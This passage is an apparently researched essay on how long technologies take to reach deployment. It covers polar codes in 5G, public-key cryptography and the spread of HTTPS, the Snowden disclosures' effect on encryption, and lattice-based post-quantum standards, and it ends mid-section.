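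The encoder can leave bits out by puncturing or shortening. In puncturing, the receiver treats the missing bits as erasures. This makes exactly 28 positions useless, so the designer has to freeze them. In shortening, the encoder ensures that the missing bits are always 0, so the receiver already knows them, but this requires freezing some of the most reliable positions. Puncturing tends to work better at low rates and shortening at high ones, and 5G uses both.

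Deciding which positions to freeze was harder. The right choice depends on the block length and the amount of noise, and computing it for each message would take too long. The standard therefore has a single ranking of positions, which every 5G polar code uses to choose the ones it freezes. The ranking came partly from theory showing that some positions are always more reliable than others, and partly from intensive simulation. Engineers also spread some of the check bits through the message so that a decoder can drop a candidate early if it fails them.

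These changes made the 5G code different from the one in Arıkan's theorem, where the frozen positions are chosen for one particular channel and the block length grows without limit. The proof drew attention to polar codes, but 3GPP had to rely on simulations for blocks this short.

### Why was it so quick?

The timing was lucky. Tal and Vardy's repair was ready five years before March 2017, when work on the first 5G specification began after a year of study. If the repair had come in 2018, polar codes might not have been adopted until the next generation of mobile networks.

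Polar codes were also easy to adopt for the control channel. The channel needed some code, and every 5G phone and base station would need new chips anyway. Users and app developers would not notice the change. Satellite companies, by contrast, had needed high-definition television to justify replacing their customers' boxes.

AccelerComm's survey shows that no suitable chip products for polar codes existed in 2016. But universities had built or simulated dozens of decoders, and a delegate in Reno saw three companies present their own, two of them with results for dedicated chips. By June 2017, seven months after the decision, Qualcomm had a polar encoder and decoder working in the control channel of its 5G prototype, even though it had backed LDPC codes (Qualcomm, 2017). The remaining hardware work evidently took only months once companies had a reason to do it, whereas Gallager's decoder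 had needed more computing power than the affordable machines of its day could provide.

Polar codes also had a powerful sponsor in Huawei, which saw their potential in 2010, a year after the journal paper, according to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*. A patent search by ABI Research found that Huawei held about 23 percent of the granted polar-code patents. LDPC codes had no such backer at Codex. TelecomLead's *Huawei presents award to 5G innovator Erdal Arikan* reports Arıkan as saying that polar codes would not have reached a standard in under ten years without Huawei's directors and engineers. Most of the other large equipment makers preferred other codes in 2016, which supports his claim, although people tend to be generous when accepting awards. Without Huawei, the control channel would probably have used a different code.

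### The decades before the proof

Tal has called the seven years from discovery to adoption "remarkably fast for this kind of technology". Arıkan (2016), in *On the Origin of Polar Coding*, starts the history much earlier, with the cutoff rate, the old barrier for decoding convolutional codes.

In 1965 Mark Pinsker showed that this barrier could be moved. He combined outer convolutional codes with an inner block code that reduced the channel's errors first, and reached any rate below capacity with a constant amount of computation per bit. But the constant included optimal decoding of the inner code, which made it so large that the scheme was useless in practice.

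James Massey found a simpler case in 1981. A channel that carries one of four symbols and erases half of them has a capacity of 1 bit per use and a cutoff rate of 0.68. The symbols can be labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with separate codes and decoders for the left-hand bits and the right-hand bits. Splitting the channel this way leaves the total capacity unchanged but raises the total cutoff rate to 0.83. Massey's method did not work for channels that carry only bits.

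Arıkan came across both results in the 1980s while writing his doctoral thesis at MIT, and explaining them became a central theme of his research. By then engineers had largely abandoned the kind of decoder that the cutoff rate applies to. In 2006 he published a way of combining and splitting channels that raised the cutoff rate, but he had not yet thought of repeating the step. To choose the basic step for polar codes, he went through all 24 ways of rearranging the four values of a pair of bits. He still meant the result to be only an inner code, with convolutional outer codes as in Pinsker's scheme, but it was so reliable that he could remove the outer codes.

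*A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) credits another researcher with discovering the construction independently, but without proving that it reaches capacity.

The idea therefore came more than 20 years after Arıkan's first work on the problem and 43 years after Pinsker's paper. Those years shouldn't all count as a delay in deployment, since nobody had anything to deploy yet. Tal's seven years measure how fast a finished theorem can get into a standard when it has a sponsor and the standard has an open slot, so they are a poor guide for a field that doesn't have its theorem yet.

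### 6G and the milestones

As of 2026, 3GPP is still studying 6G and plans to write the first specification in its Release 21. Niu and colleagues list researchers' hopes for polar codes in 6G, including better codes for very short messages, designs for channels whose strength fluctuates, and closer integration with the way a radio turns bits into signals. 3GPP has not committed to any of these.

| Milestone | Polar codes |
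|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1948 (Shannon's capacity) |
| Proof of possibility | 1948 for codes in general, 2008 for polar codes |
| Practical construction | 2011–2012 (list decoding with a checksum) |
| First real system | Commercial 5G networks, 2019 |
| Standard | Decision in November 2016, full 5G specification in June 2018 |
| Default use | 5G phones, from 2019 |

The decision in Reno came a little over eight years after Arıkan's preprint, and phones using polar codes went on sale about eleven years after it. The standard came before the first real system because a phone can't use a code that the network doesn't also use. Polar codes were the default from the first networks, since the standard specifies no other code for these control messages. According to the Qualcomm Institute, Vardy has since said that billions of 5G chipsets use the technology.

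## How did public-key cryptography become part of the web?

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange private messages over a line that anyone can tap. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, before the web existed. Browsers began to support it in 1995, but in early 2013 most web traffic was still unencrypted.

### The problem of sharing keys

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of a secret message needed the same key, and had to exchange it by a route that was already secure. The Sunday Telegraph's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and the US government moving tons of keys around the world every day. A network of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people need 499,500 keys for every pair to talk privately. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie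 and Hellman, 1976) called key distribution a major barrier to doing business over computer networks, because nobody could expect a company to wait for a courier before writing to a new customer.

Diffie and Hellman proposed a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime 19 and the base 2.

1. Alice picks a secret number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ on division by 19, which is 13.
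2. Bob picks 7 and sends the remainder of 2⁷, which is 14.
3. Alice raises 14 to the power 5, and Bob raises 13 to the power 7. Both get the remainder 10, because both have in effect calculated 2³⁵.

An eavesdropper sees 19, 2, 13 and 14. The obvious way to find the key is to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 19, a problem called the discrete logarithm. This is easy with a prime as small as 19. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman calculated that users need at most 400 multiplications to compute each power, while the best attack the two knew takes about 10³⁰ operations. They could not prove that there was no faster attack, or that an eavesdropper had to find a logarithm at all. Mathematicians later published much faster attacks, and designers now use primes of 2,048 bits or more.

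Ralph Merkle had independently found another solution, in which the attacker's work grows as the square of the users' work. Users had to transmit so many possible keys that the method was of little practical use. In a 2002 preface to Hellman (1978), Hellman wrote that the 1976 exchange should carry Merkle's name too.

### RSA

Diffie and Hellman also described a system in which each person has two keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting, but they had no practical example. In 1977 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied one, now known as RSA, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*.

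It works in the same way as the earlier example with 33. Take n = 5 × 11 = 55, with the public exponent 3 and the private exponent 27. A lap is now 4 × 10 = 40 steps, and 3 × 27 = 81 is two laps plus one. The message 2 becomes 2³ = 8. To decrypt it, the owner needs the remainder of 8²⁷ on division by 55, which she can find quickly by repeated squaring:

| Power of 8 | 8¹ | 8² | 8⁴ | 8⁸ | 8¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
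| Remainder | 8 | 9 | 26 | 16 | 36 |

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, she multiplies 36 × 16 × 9 × 8 = 41,472, which leaves 2.

Squaring makes the method practical even when the exponent has 200 digits. Rivest and colleagues estimated that a fast computer would need a few seconds per message, but that factoring a 200-digit n with the best algorithm they knew would take 3.8 billion years at a million operations a second. Researchers factored a 200-digit number in 2005, using better algorithms and faster machines.

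The owner can also apply the private exponent first, which produces a signature. To sign the message 2, she raises it to the power 27 and gets the remainder 18. Anyone can check that 18³ = 5,832 leaves the remainder 2, but with numbers of realistic size only she could have produced the signature. The web later came to depend on signatures at least as much as on secrecy.

### The earlier discovery at GCHQ

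Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had made the same discoveries in secret. One of them, Ellis, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing keys was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s, and that everyone thought secret communication was impossible unless the receiver already had some secret knowledge. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone line on which the receiver adds noise and then subtracts it. In 1970 he proved that the receiver could take part in ordinary encryption in a similar way, though his proof used imaginary look-up tables that would have been too large to build.

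Ellis needed a practical version, but his number theory was weak. A new recruit, Cocks, supplied one in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes RSA with n itself as the public exponent. Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a different scheme that also used powers, and Williamson went on to find the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published. According to The Sunday Telegraph, Cocks and Williamson each took less than an hour to find a method after hearing about the problem. Much of the nearly four-year delay therefore came from the problem not reaching the right people.

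GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. It had been about to disclose the work in 1987, but became more cautious when a retired intelligence officer published the memoir *Spycatcher*.

Secrecy kept the public from benefiting from the discovery, but it doesn't explain why GCHQ made so little use of it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British missed the discovery's significance because an army distributes keys down its chain of command and has no need to talk to strangers. That can't be the whole explanation if Ellis was right that the armed forces found key management difficult.

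Slow computation and doubts about security probably mattered too. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (August 1976), Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was secure. He guessed that one exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes, and regretted that he lacked the background to follow the latest work on computational complexity. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, points out that an academic in that position could have asked experts anywhere in the world.

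Outsiders moved faster once the idea was public. Campbell describes an American designer of arms-treaty verification systems who read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

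### A definition of secure encryption

RSA as first published always encrypts the same message to the same result under a given public key, so an eavesdropper can easily guess short or predictable messages, such as "yes" or "no", without any factoring. If she suspects that the message is 2, she can calculate 2³ and see that it matches the 8 that was sent.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, defined what a secure encryption system should achieve. Seeing an encrypted message should barely improve what an adversary can efficiently work out about the original, even if she knows the encryption method.

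A system can meet this definition only if its encryption involves chance. Goldwasser and Micali's own system encrypts one bit at a time. In a small example with n = 55, the sender picks a random number r, then sends the remainder of r² after division by 55 to encrypt a 0, or the remainder of 2r² to encrypt a 1. With r = 4 or r = 8, a 0 becomes 16 or 9, and a 1 becomes 32 or 18. The key's owner knows that 5 is a factor of 55, so she divides the number she receives by 5. The remainder is 1 or 4 if the bit was 0, and 2 or 3 if it was 1. When n is large, nobody has published a fast way to tell the two cases apart without knowing the factors of n. Goldwasser and Micali proved that an attacker who could learn anything about the message could also solve this problem.

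At realistic key sizes, each bit of a message becomes about 1,000 bits when encrypted, which is far too much data for web pages. The designers of early web encryption instead added random padding to a message before applying RSA. This followed the idea behind the definition but had no security proof. The lack of a proof did not delay the web, although cryptographers later used the definition to design better padding.

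### Binding keys to names

The 1976 exchange gives Alice a shared key but doesn't verify that the other person is Bob. An attacker who controls the line can carry out one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, then read each message before passing it on. Public keys have the same problem if the attacker can replace Bob's key with her own.

Diffie and Hellman wanted keys listed in a public directory that nobody could alter without permission. Rivest and colleagues suggested that the directory sign its answers and that each user collect the directory's own key in person when joining. Either way, people would have to keep consulting the directory. In his MIT undergraduate thesis, *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (1978), Kohnfelder proposed certificates instead. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name, and the key's owner can hand it to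 anyone.

Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements for websites. VeriSign, one of the first, started in 1995. Browsers come with a list of the authorities' public keys, so web users rely on the authorities being honest and careful, which no theorem about factoring can guarantee.

### Computation, a protocol and online payment

Public-key operations are much slower than conventional encryption. Rivest and colleagues had already suggested using RSA only to send a short key for a faster cipher. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, did this in its Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), released in 1995. A connection starts with four steps:

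1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the ciphers it can use.
2. The server replies with its own random number, its choice of cipher and its certificate.
3. The browser checks the certificate, makes up a secret and sends it encrypted with the server's public key.
4. Both sides calculate the same keys from the secret and the two random numbers, and use the faster cipher from then on.

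Netscape replaced this version in 1996 because it had security flaws. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes standards for the internet, published a revised form of the replacement in 1999 as Transport Layer Security (TLS).

Until the early 1990s, rules on the US government's backbone network restricted commercial traffic, and there was little to buy online. As commerce moved online, Netscape wanted people to feel safe typing credit card numbers into a browser, and shops had a reason to pay for certificates and more powerful servers. *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* describes the early users of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, as a few sites, mostly related to e-commerce.

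Computers had been fast enough for some years by then. Lotus Notes, an office program with RSA built in, went on sale in 1989. Limited computing power was a serious obstacle in the late 1970s, but in the early 1990s the main thing missing was a web with something to protect.

### Patents and export controls

MIT held the American patent on RSA from 1983 until September 2000. Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* records that Diffie, Hellman and Merkle had a patent on the key exchange. That patent expired in 1997. Netscape had a license for RSA, so online shoppers never had to think about the RSA patent. It was a bigger problem for free software. Philip Zimmermann, who gave away an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, got into a dispute over the patent, and American companies that wanted to use free web server software with encryption needed a license.

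Export controls affected more people. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and according to The Irish Times, the National Security Agency (NSA) routinely blocked the technology. In the mid-1990s American companies could generally export browsers only if the cipher's key had at most 40 secret bits and the RSA number at most 512 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, so a machine that tries a million a second needs at most 13 days to find the right one. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find one using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The domestic version of Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, but many Americans ended up with the weaker export version because it was easier to download.

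The government lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000, but many servers continued to accept the weakened keys. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick up-to-date browsers into using them, so the restrictions were still making web connections less secure 15 years after most of them were lifted.

Patents and export controls made encryption more expensive and less secure in the 1990s. But both obstacles had largely gone by the end of 2000, so they are a poor explanation for why most of the web was still unencrypted twelve years later.

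### Elliptic curves

In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed a version of the key exchange that uses points on an elliptic curve. The points are solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by a prime. A rule for "adding" two points always gives another point on the curve. Alice adds a public starting point to itself a secret number of times and sends the result to Bob. Bob does the same with his own secret number and sends his result to Alice. Each then adds the point they received to itself, using the same secret number as before.

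Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter. A 256-bit curve gives roughly the same protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key. Diffie and Hellman had guessed that an attacker's work would grow as the square root of the prime. That was too optimistic for their own system, but the best published attacks on well-chosen curves do require about that much work.

American standards bodies approved elliptic-curve signatures in 1999 and 2000, and a specification for using the curves in TLS followed in 2006. Google made them its usual choice for key exchange in late 2011, and by the mid-2010s most encrypted web connections used them. This took about 30 years, even though the mathematics was ready at the start. Cryptographers wanted time to look for attacks, and Certicom, a Canadian company, held patents on some efficient methods. RSA was also already installed and worked well enough, so there was little reason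 to switch until longer RSA keys became a burden on servers and phones.

### The web in early 2013

Google led the wider move to HTTPS from about 2008, starting with email and then adding searches by logged-in users. Twitter and Facebook followed.

The best measurements from this period come from Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), who monitored about 25,000 homes served by a large European internet provider for *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*. According to APNIC's *The Cost of The “S” in HTTPS* (2014), their chart starts in April 2012 with HTTPS at about 18 percent of web connections and less than 10 percent of the data. Between the first weeks of April 2013 and April 2014, HTTPS's share of downloaded data rose by 13.8 percentage points and more than doubled, so it must have been below 14 percent in April 2013. On mobile networks, encrypted traffic was typically about 5 percent around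 2012, according to *HTTPS is taking over mobile* (2014).

These figures cover particular networks, not the whole web, and they depend on which traffic is counted. Naylor and colleagues found that most downloaded data was unencrypted in 2012, but 45.7 percent of uploaded data was already encrypted, probably because uploads include passwords and private messages.

Processing power was no longer much of an obstacle. Naylor and colleagues quote Google's Gmail team as saying that encryption accounted for less than 1 percent of the processor load on its servers. But the extra messages at the start of a connection still took time. On a 3G phone network, about 90 percent of the 500 most popular sites took at least half a second longer to load with HTTPS. Certificates could cost up to $1,999 a year, and Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2017) note the argument that their cost and complexity were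 major barriers. Some older browsers also required every encrypted site to have its own internet address. Website owners had to handle these problems, while most of the benefit went to their visitors. A shop that took card payments had a good reason to use HTTPS, but a newspaper had much less reason to before Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance in June 2013.

| Milestone | Public-key encryption on the web | Elliptic curves |
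|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1976 for public-key systems, 1982 for secure encryption | Same |
| Proof of possibility | 1982, given a hardness assumption | Same |
| Practical construction | 1976 (key exchange), 1977 (RSA) | 1985 |
| First real system | By 1986 for test-site monitors, 1995 for browsers | By 2009 (Bitcoin's signatures) |
| Standard | SSL in 1995, TLS in 1999 | 1999–2000 for signatures, 2006 for TLS |
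| Default use | Not reached by early 2013 | Mid-2010s, among encrypted web connections |

The key exchange took 19 years to get from publication to the first browsers with SSL, or 25 years counting from Ellis's secret proof. In early 2013, 36 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, web encryption had been a standard for over a decade but was still far from the default.

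## Did the Snowden disclosures speed up the use of encryption?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had copied. This was a demand shock, an event that suddenly makes more people want a technology that already exists. The disclosures almost certainly sped up the use of encryption, but there is little evidence for the only official estimate, which is that they sped it up by seven years.

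### What the documents showed

The Snowden documents described secret court orders that made companies hand over data, and the tapping of communications lines. HTTPS stops someone who taps a line from reading the pages sent over it, but most pages didn't use HTTPS in 2013. It doesn't protect against a court order, because the website can read what its users send.

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were also collecting data from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Gmail already used HTTPS, but Google's servers decrypted each message on arrival and then copied it between data centers over fiber-optic lines without encrypting it again. Anyone who tapped those lines could read the message without breaking a cipher.

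Schneier, who helped journalists interpret the Snowden documents, recalls in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) that security experts had long assumed the NSA did the kinds of things the documents described, but had never worked out the details. Badii adds that many engineers had thought routine mass surveillance was too expensive to be practical. The documents also raised suspicions that the NSA had weakened a standard for generating random numbers.

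### Who reacted

According to the Washington Post, Google approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centers, and sped it up in June 2013. In March 2014 it made HTTPS compulsory for Gmail. Yahoo was further behind. It made HTTPS the default for its email only in January 2014, and finished encrypting the links between its data centers at the end of March.

Email also travels between the servers of different companies. Most of that traffic was unencrypted in 2013, but Farrell and colleagues report that mail services have since come to encrypt more than 90 percent of it.

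Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) started discussing a response in July 2013. Their discussions led to a short statement, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which calls mass monitoring a technical attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. In practice, Bray (2014) explained in a blog post, designers must be able to say how they considered such monitoring and justify their decisions. The final round of comments ran to more than 1,000 emails because some participants did not want the message in an official document. Work on a new version of TLS also began in 2014, mainly because of a series of attacks on older versions. The new version also hides more of a connection's opening messages from anyone watching the network.

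WhatsApp went further with end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' phones hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. It started adding this in November 2014, using a protocol developed by the makers of the Signal app, which repeats an elliptic-curve key exchange throughout a conversation. By April 5, 2016, WhatsApp had switched it on for all of its roughly one billion users. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Snowden, because Apple's iMessage had offered end-to-end encryption since 2011, and Jan Koum, a WhatsApp founder, cited his Soviet childhood as a reason for caring about private conversation.

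### The seven-year estimate

Three weeks later James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told journalists that the disclosures had brought commercial encryption forward by seven years. When The Intercept asked about the figure, he attributed it to the NSA and said that what the agency "had forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago, was accelerated to now".

This explanation doesn't obviously give seven years. If the NSA predicted in 2013 that encryption would reach a certain level in 2020, and it reached that level in 2016, the gain was four years. A gain of seven years would require a forecast of 2023. Clapper also didn't say what the NSA had measured, which might have been users, messages or products. He was arguing that the leaks had damaged intelligence work, so he had a reason to favor a large number.

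Amie Stepanovich of Access Now, a digital rights group, told NBC News in an interview published by NBC Bay Area that Clapper was speculating about what would have happened without the disclosures, and that she didn't know what metric he was using. A journalist requested the NSA's analysis under the Freedom of Information Act. The correspondence in MuckRock's *NSA analysis of post-Snowden spread of strong encryption* (2016) shows that the NSA confused this request with one about a browser vulnerability. It ends with a refusal, but it is unclear which request the NSA refused.

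The cryptographer Matthew Green objected to the idea of acceleration. He told FCW (*Clapper*) that smartphones and messaging services had already created the conditions for end-to-end encryption, and that Snowden, "or rather, the NSA", had made the case for deploying it. His objection is a good one if Clapper meant the development of the technology. But making the case for deployment can also shorten a lag when the technology is ready but few people use it.

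### How much of the web is encrypted?

No published series of page loads covers June 2013. The earliest, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, starts in July 2014 with data from Chrome. Before that there are only counts of network traffic and certificates.

Chrome and Firefox count page loads on the devices of users who share statistics. The encrypted share of those loads depends on how people browse, so small differences between series mean little. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who run the same Google search and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only the Google page, one load in ten, is encrypted. The other uses the back button and reloads Google each time, which raises the encrypted share to half.

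The Chrome figures for later years come from Google (2016), Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* and Thompson, Acer and colleagues' *HTTPS by default* (2025). The Firefox figures come from *10 years* (2025) by ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

| Date | Share using HTTPS | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Below 7% | Data downloaded through one European provider (Naylor and colleagues) |
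| January 2014 | About 20% | Web traffic on one Japanese link (Felt and colleagues) |
| 2014 | 13.8% | Data downloaded through the same European provider (Felt and colleagues) |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Chrome page loads (Thompson and colleagues) |
| November 2016 | Over 50% | Chrome page loads on desktop (Google) |
| January 2017 | About 40% | Web traffic on the same Japanese link (Felt and colleagues) |
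| Autumn 2017 | 64% on Android, over 75% on Macs | Chrome traffic (Neowin) |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Chrome page loads (Thompson and colleagues) |
| 2025 | 95% on Windows, 98% without private sites | Chrome page loads (Thompson and colleagues) |
| 2025 | About 80% worldwide, close to 95% in the US | Firefox connections (ISRG) |

The gap between the browsers is large, and the starting point for Firefox is uncertain. ISRG puts it below 30 percent, while its director, Aas (2025), says in *A Note from our Executive Director* that 39 percent of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started. But all the series rise steeply after 2015, and both browsers' figures have been fairly flat since about 2020.

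Much of the web traffic that is still unencrypted is on private networks. Many home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so there is no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate for it. Attack & Defense's *HTTPS First in Firefox 136* (2025) describes a study of Firefox in which 7.9 percent of page loads stayed unencrypted. Local pages made up 5.5 of those 7.9 percentage points.

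### Rival explanations

Let's Encrypt removed two of the main obstacles, price and effort. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site, and administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues, in *Let’s Encrypt*. Let's Encrypt charges nothing and has automated the work:

1. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for its domain.
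2. Let's Encrypt sets a test that only someone in control of the domain can pass, such as putting a certain file on the site.
3. It checks the file and issues a certificate that lasts 90 days.
4. The software installs the certificate and later repeats the process to renew it.

The plan for Let's Encrypt predates the Snowden disclosures. Two groups, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, were working on automated certificates in 2012. They joined forces in May 2013, the month before the first Snowden article, and opened the service to the public in December 2015. The disclosures may have made it easier to find sponsors.

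Google gave sites another reason to switch in August 2014, when it began using HTTPS as a signal in its search rankings, though it called the signal very lightweight. HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, followed in 2015. Its specification allows unencrypted connections, but the major browsers support it only with encryption. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people about to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages, and in July 2018 Chrome began labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure". Since October 2026 Chrome has asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

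Felt and colleagues attribute the growth in HTTPS among the most popular sites in 2016 to public demand and to browser features that work only over HTTPS. For smaller sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These explanations are informed opinion, since they measured how many sites switched but not why.

### Telling the causes apart

The best evidence for a Snowden effect is the timing. At the European provider, HTTPS's share of downloaded data more than doubled between April 2013 and April 2014, before the ranking signal, HTTP/2, Let's Encrypt or the browser warnings. But Facebook, which finished moving its users to HTTPS in July 2013, had started in November 2012, before the disclosures. The number of popular sites with certificates also grew by 23 percent in scans from 2012 and 2013, so HTTPS was already spreading.

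Encryption of email between servers also rose greatly, even though search rankings and browser warnings don't affect it. This suggests that the large providers had other reasons to act, and the disclosures are an obvious candidate.

Let's Encrypt explains the number of encrypted sites better than the number of encrypted page loads. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates, but they secured only 3.6 percent of new connections in the test version of Firefox. People spend much of their time on a few large sites, which could easily afford certificates. Among long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt, three quarters had previously used certificates from another authority.

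Differences between countries complicate every explanation for the spread of HTTPS. In February 2017, Chrome on Windows loaded 63 percent of pages over HTTPS in the United States, compared with 36 percent in Japan. Japanese site owners could get the same free certificates, and Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap.

Researchers could run better tests. Some hosting companies turned on free certificates for all their customers at once, and those sites could be compared with similar ones hosted elsewhere. Researchers could also use the time between the two Chrome warnings. If the warnings mattered, pages with password boxes should have switched faster than other pages from early 2017, and the difference should have narrowed after July 2018. The effect of the disclosures is harder to isolate because the whole world heard about them at about the same time. The most useful evidence would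 be internal plans and forecasts from before June 2013, including the NSA's.

For web pages, a gain of seven years is hard to believe. It would mean that, without Snowden, desktop Chrome users would not have reached the halfway mark until 2023, about seven years after Let's Encrypt began giving away certificates. One to three years seems more likely, but that is a guess. The gain could have been larger for messaging, where free certificates and search rankings played no part.

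### What the remaining delay consisted of

None of these changes needed new mathematics. Let's Encrypt issues ordinary certificates, the kind browsers had accepted since the 1990s. It cost about $3 million to run in 2018, so a small nonprofit could remove the barrier that certificate prices had posed.

Demand alone was not enough either. DANE, a system published in 2012, lets site owners vouch for their own keys through the internet's domain name system. It was available throughout the Snowden affair, yet no major browser supported it, as Aas and colleagues point out. Sites gained nothing from using DANE without browser support, and browser makers had no reason to add that support until sites used it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by getting IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, to vouch for its certificates.

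When Chrome's engineers contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads in 2025, they found that switching to encryption was not especially hard for many of them. For these companies, Thompson and colleagues write, the switch "simply has not received attention".

| Milestone | Encrypted web pages | End-to-end encrypted messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1976 for public-key systems, 1982 for secure encryption | Same |
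| Proof of possibility | 1982, given a hardness assumption | Same |
| Practical construction | 1976–1977 | 1991 for email (PGP) |
| First real system | 1995 | 1991 for email, 2011 for phones (iMessage) |
| Standard | SSL in 1995, TLS in 1999 | None when WhatsApp switched, first IETF standard in 2023 |
| Default use | Late 2016 on desktop, 2017 on Android | April 2016 (WhatsApp) |

HTTPS covered most page loads on desktop computers 40 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, and 21 of those years came after the first browsers with SSL.

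## What do standards bodies add between a published scheme and a deployed guarantee?

RSA, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography would fail against a large quantum computer running the algorithm that Peter Shor of Bell Labs published in 1994. Nobody has built a big enough machine yet, but replacing the internet's cryptography takes so long that the work had to start early. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptography standards for the civilian side of the US government, opened a competition for replacements in 2016 and issued the first standards in August 2024. The central idea behind the main standards dates from 2005, so the competition took nearly eight of the 19 years from idea to standard.

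### Learning with errors

One candidate, an encryption system that the coding theorist Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, predates the threat. It forces an attacker to correct errors in what looks like an arbitrary linear code. The system has held up well, but its public keys take up hundreds of kilobytes.

Most of the interest went to lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the shortest step from one point to another can be very hard. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai of IBM proved that for certain lattice problems, anyone who can solve random cases can also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. Nobody has proved a similar result for factoring. Some large numbers are easy to factor, so an RSA designer has to trust that randomly chosen ones are not.

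In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem called learning with errors, which is easier to build encryption on. It has the equation

b = As + e,

where A is a table of random numbers, s is a secret list of numbers and e is a list of small errors. All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a fixed number q. Take q = 17 and the secret s = (3, 5):

| Row of A | Exact value of As | Error | Published b |
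|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 10, 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5, 9 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| 13, 1 | 10 | +1 | 11 |

The public key consists of A and b. Without the errors, an attacker could use school algebra to find the secret from the first two rows. The errors make this method give the wrong answer, (15, 9), because the algebra multiplies them along with everything else. With only two unknowns, an attacker could still try all 289 possible secrets, but real systems have at least 512 unknowns, which is far too many for that approach.

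To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of rows. If she selects rows 1 and 4, the sums are (15, 8) on the left and 2 on the right. To send a 0, she transmits these sums unchanged. To send a 1, she first adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand number, which makes it 10. The receiver uses the secret to calculate the right-hand number without errors, which is 15 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 85, or 0 after dividing by 17 and taking the remainder. The 10 he received differs from this by 10, which is closer to 8 than to 0 (or 17, which counts as 0), so the bit is 1.

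Regev proved that anyone who could solve random cases of learning with errors could use a quantum computer to solve approximate versions of standard lattice problems, even on the hardest lattices. The proof gives no useful security estimate for the parameter sizes people use in practice, so designers choose those sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

The early versions were also too bulky. In 2010 Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev described a structured version in which one row of A determines many others. The main NIST standard, ML-KEM, uses a similar structure. At its middle security level, it has 768 unknowns and needs a table of 2,304 entries, compared with 589,824 without the structure. The smaller table makes ML-KEM fast enough for phones, but the structure gives attackers a pattern to look for.

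### What the competition produced

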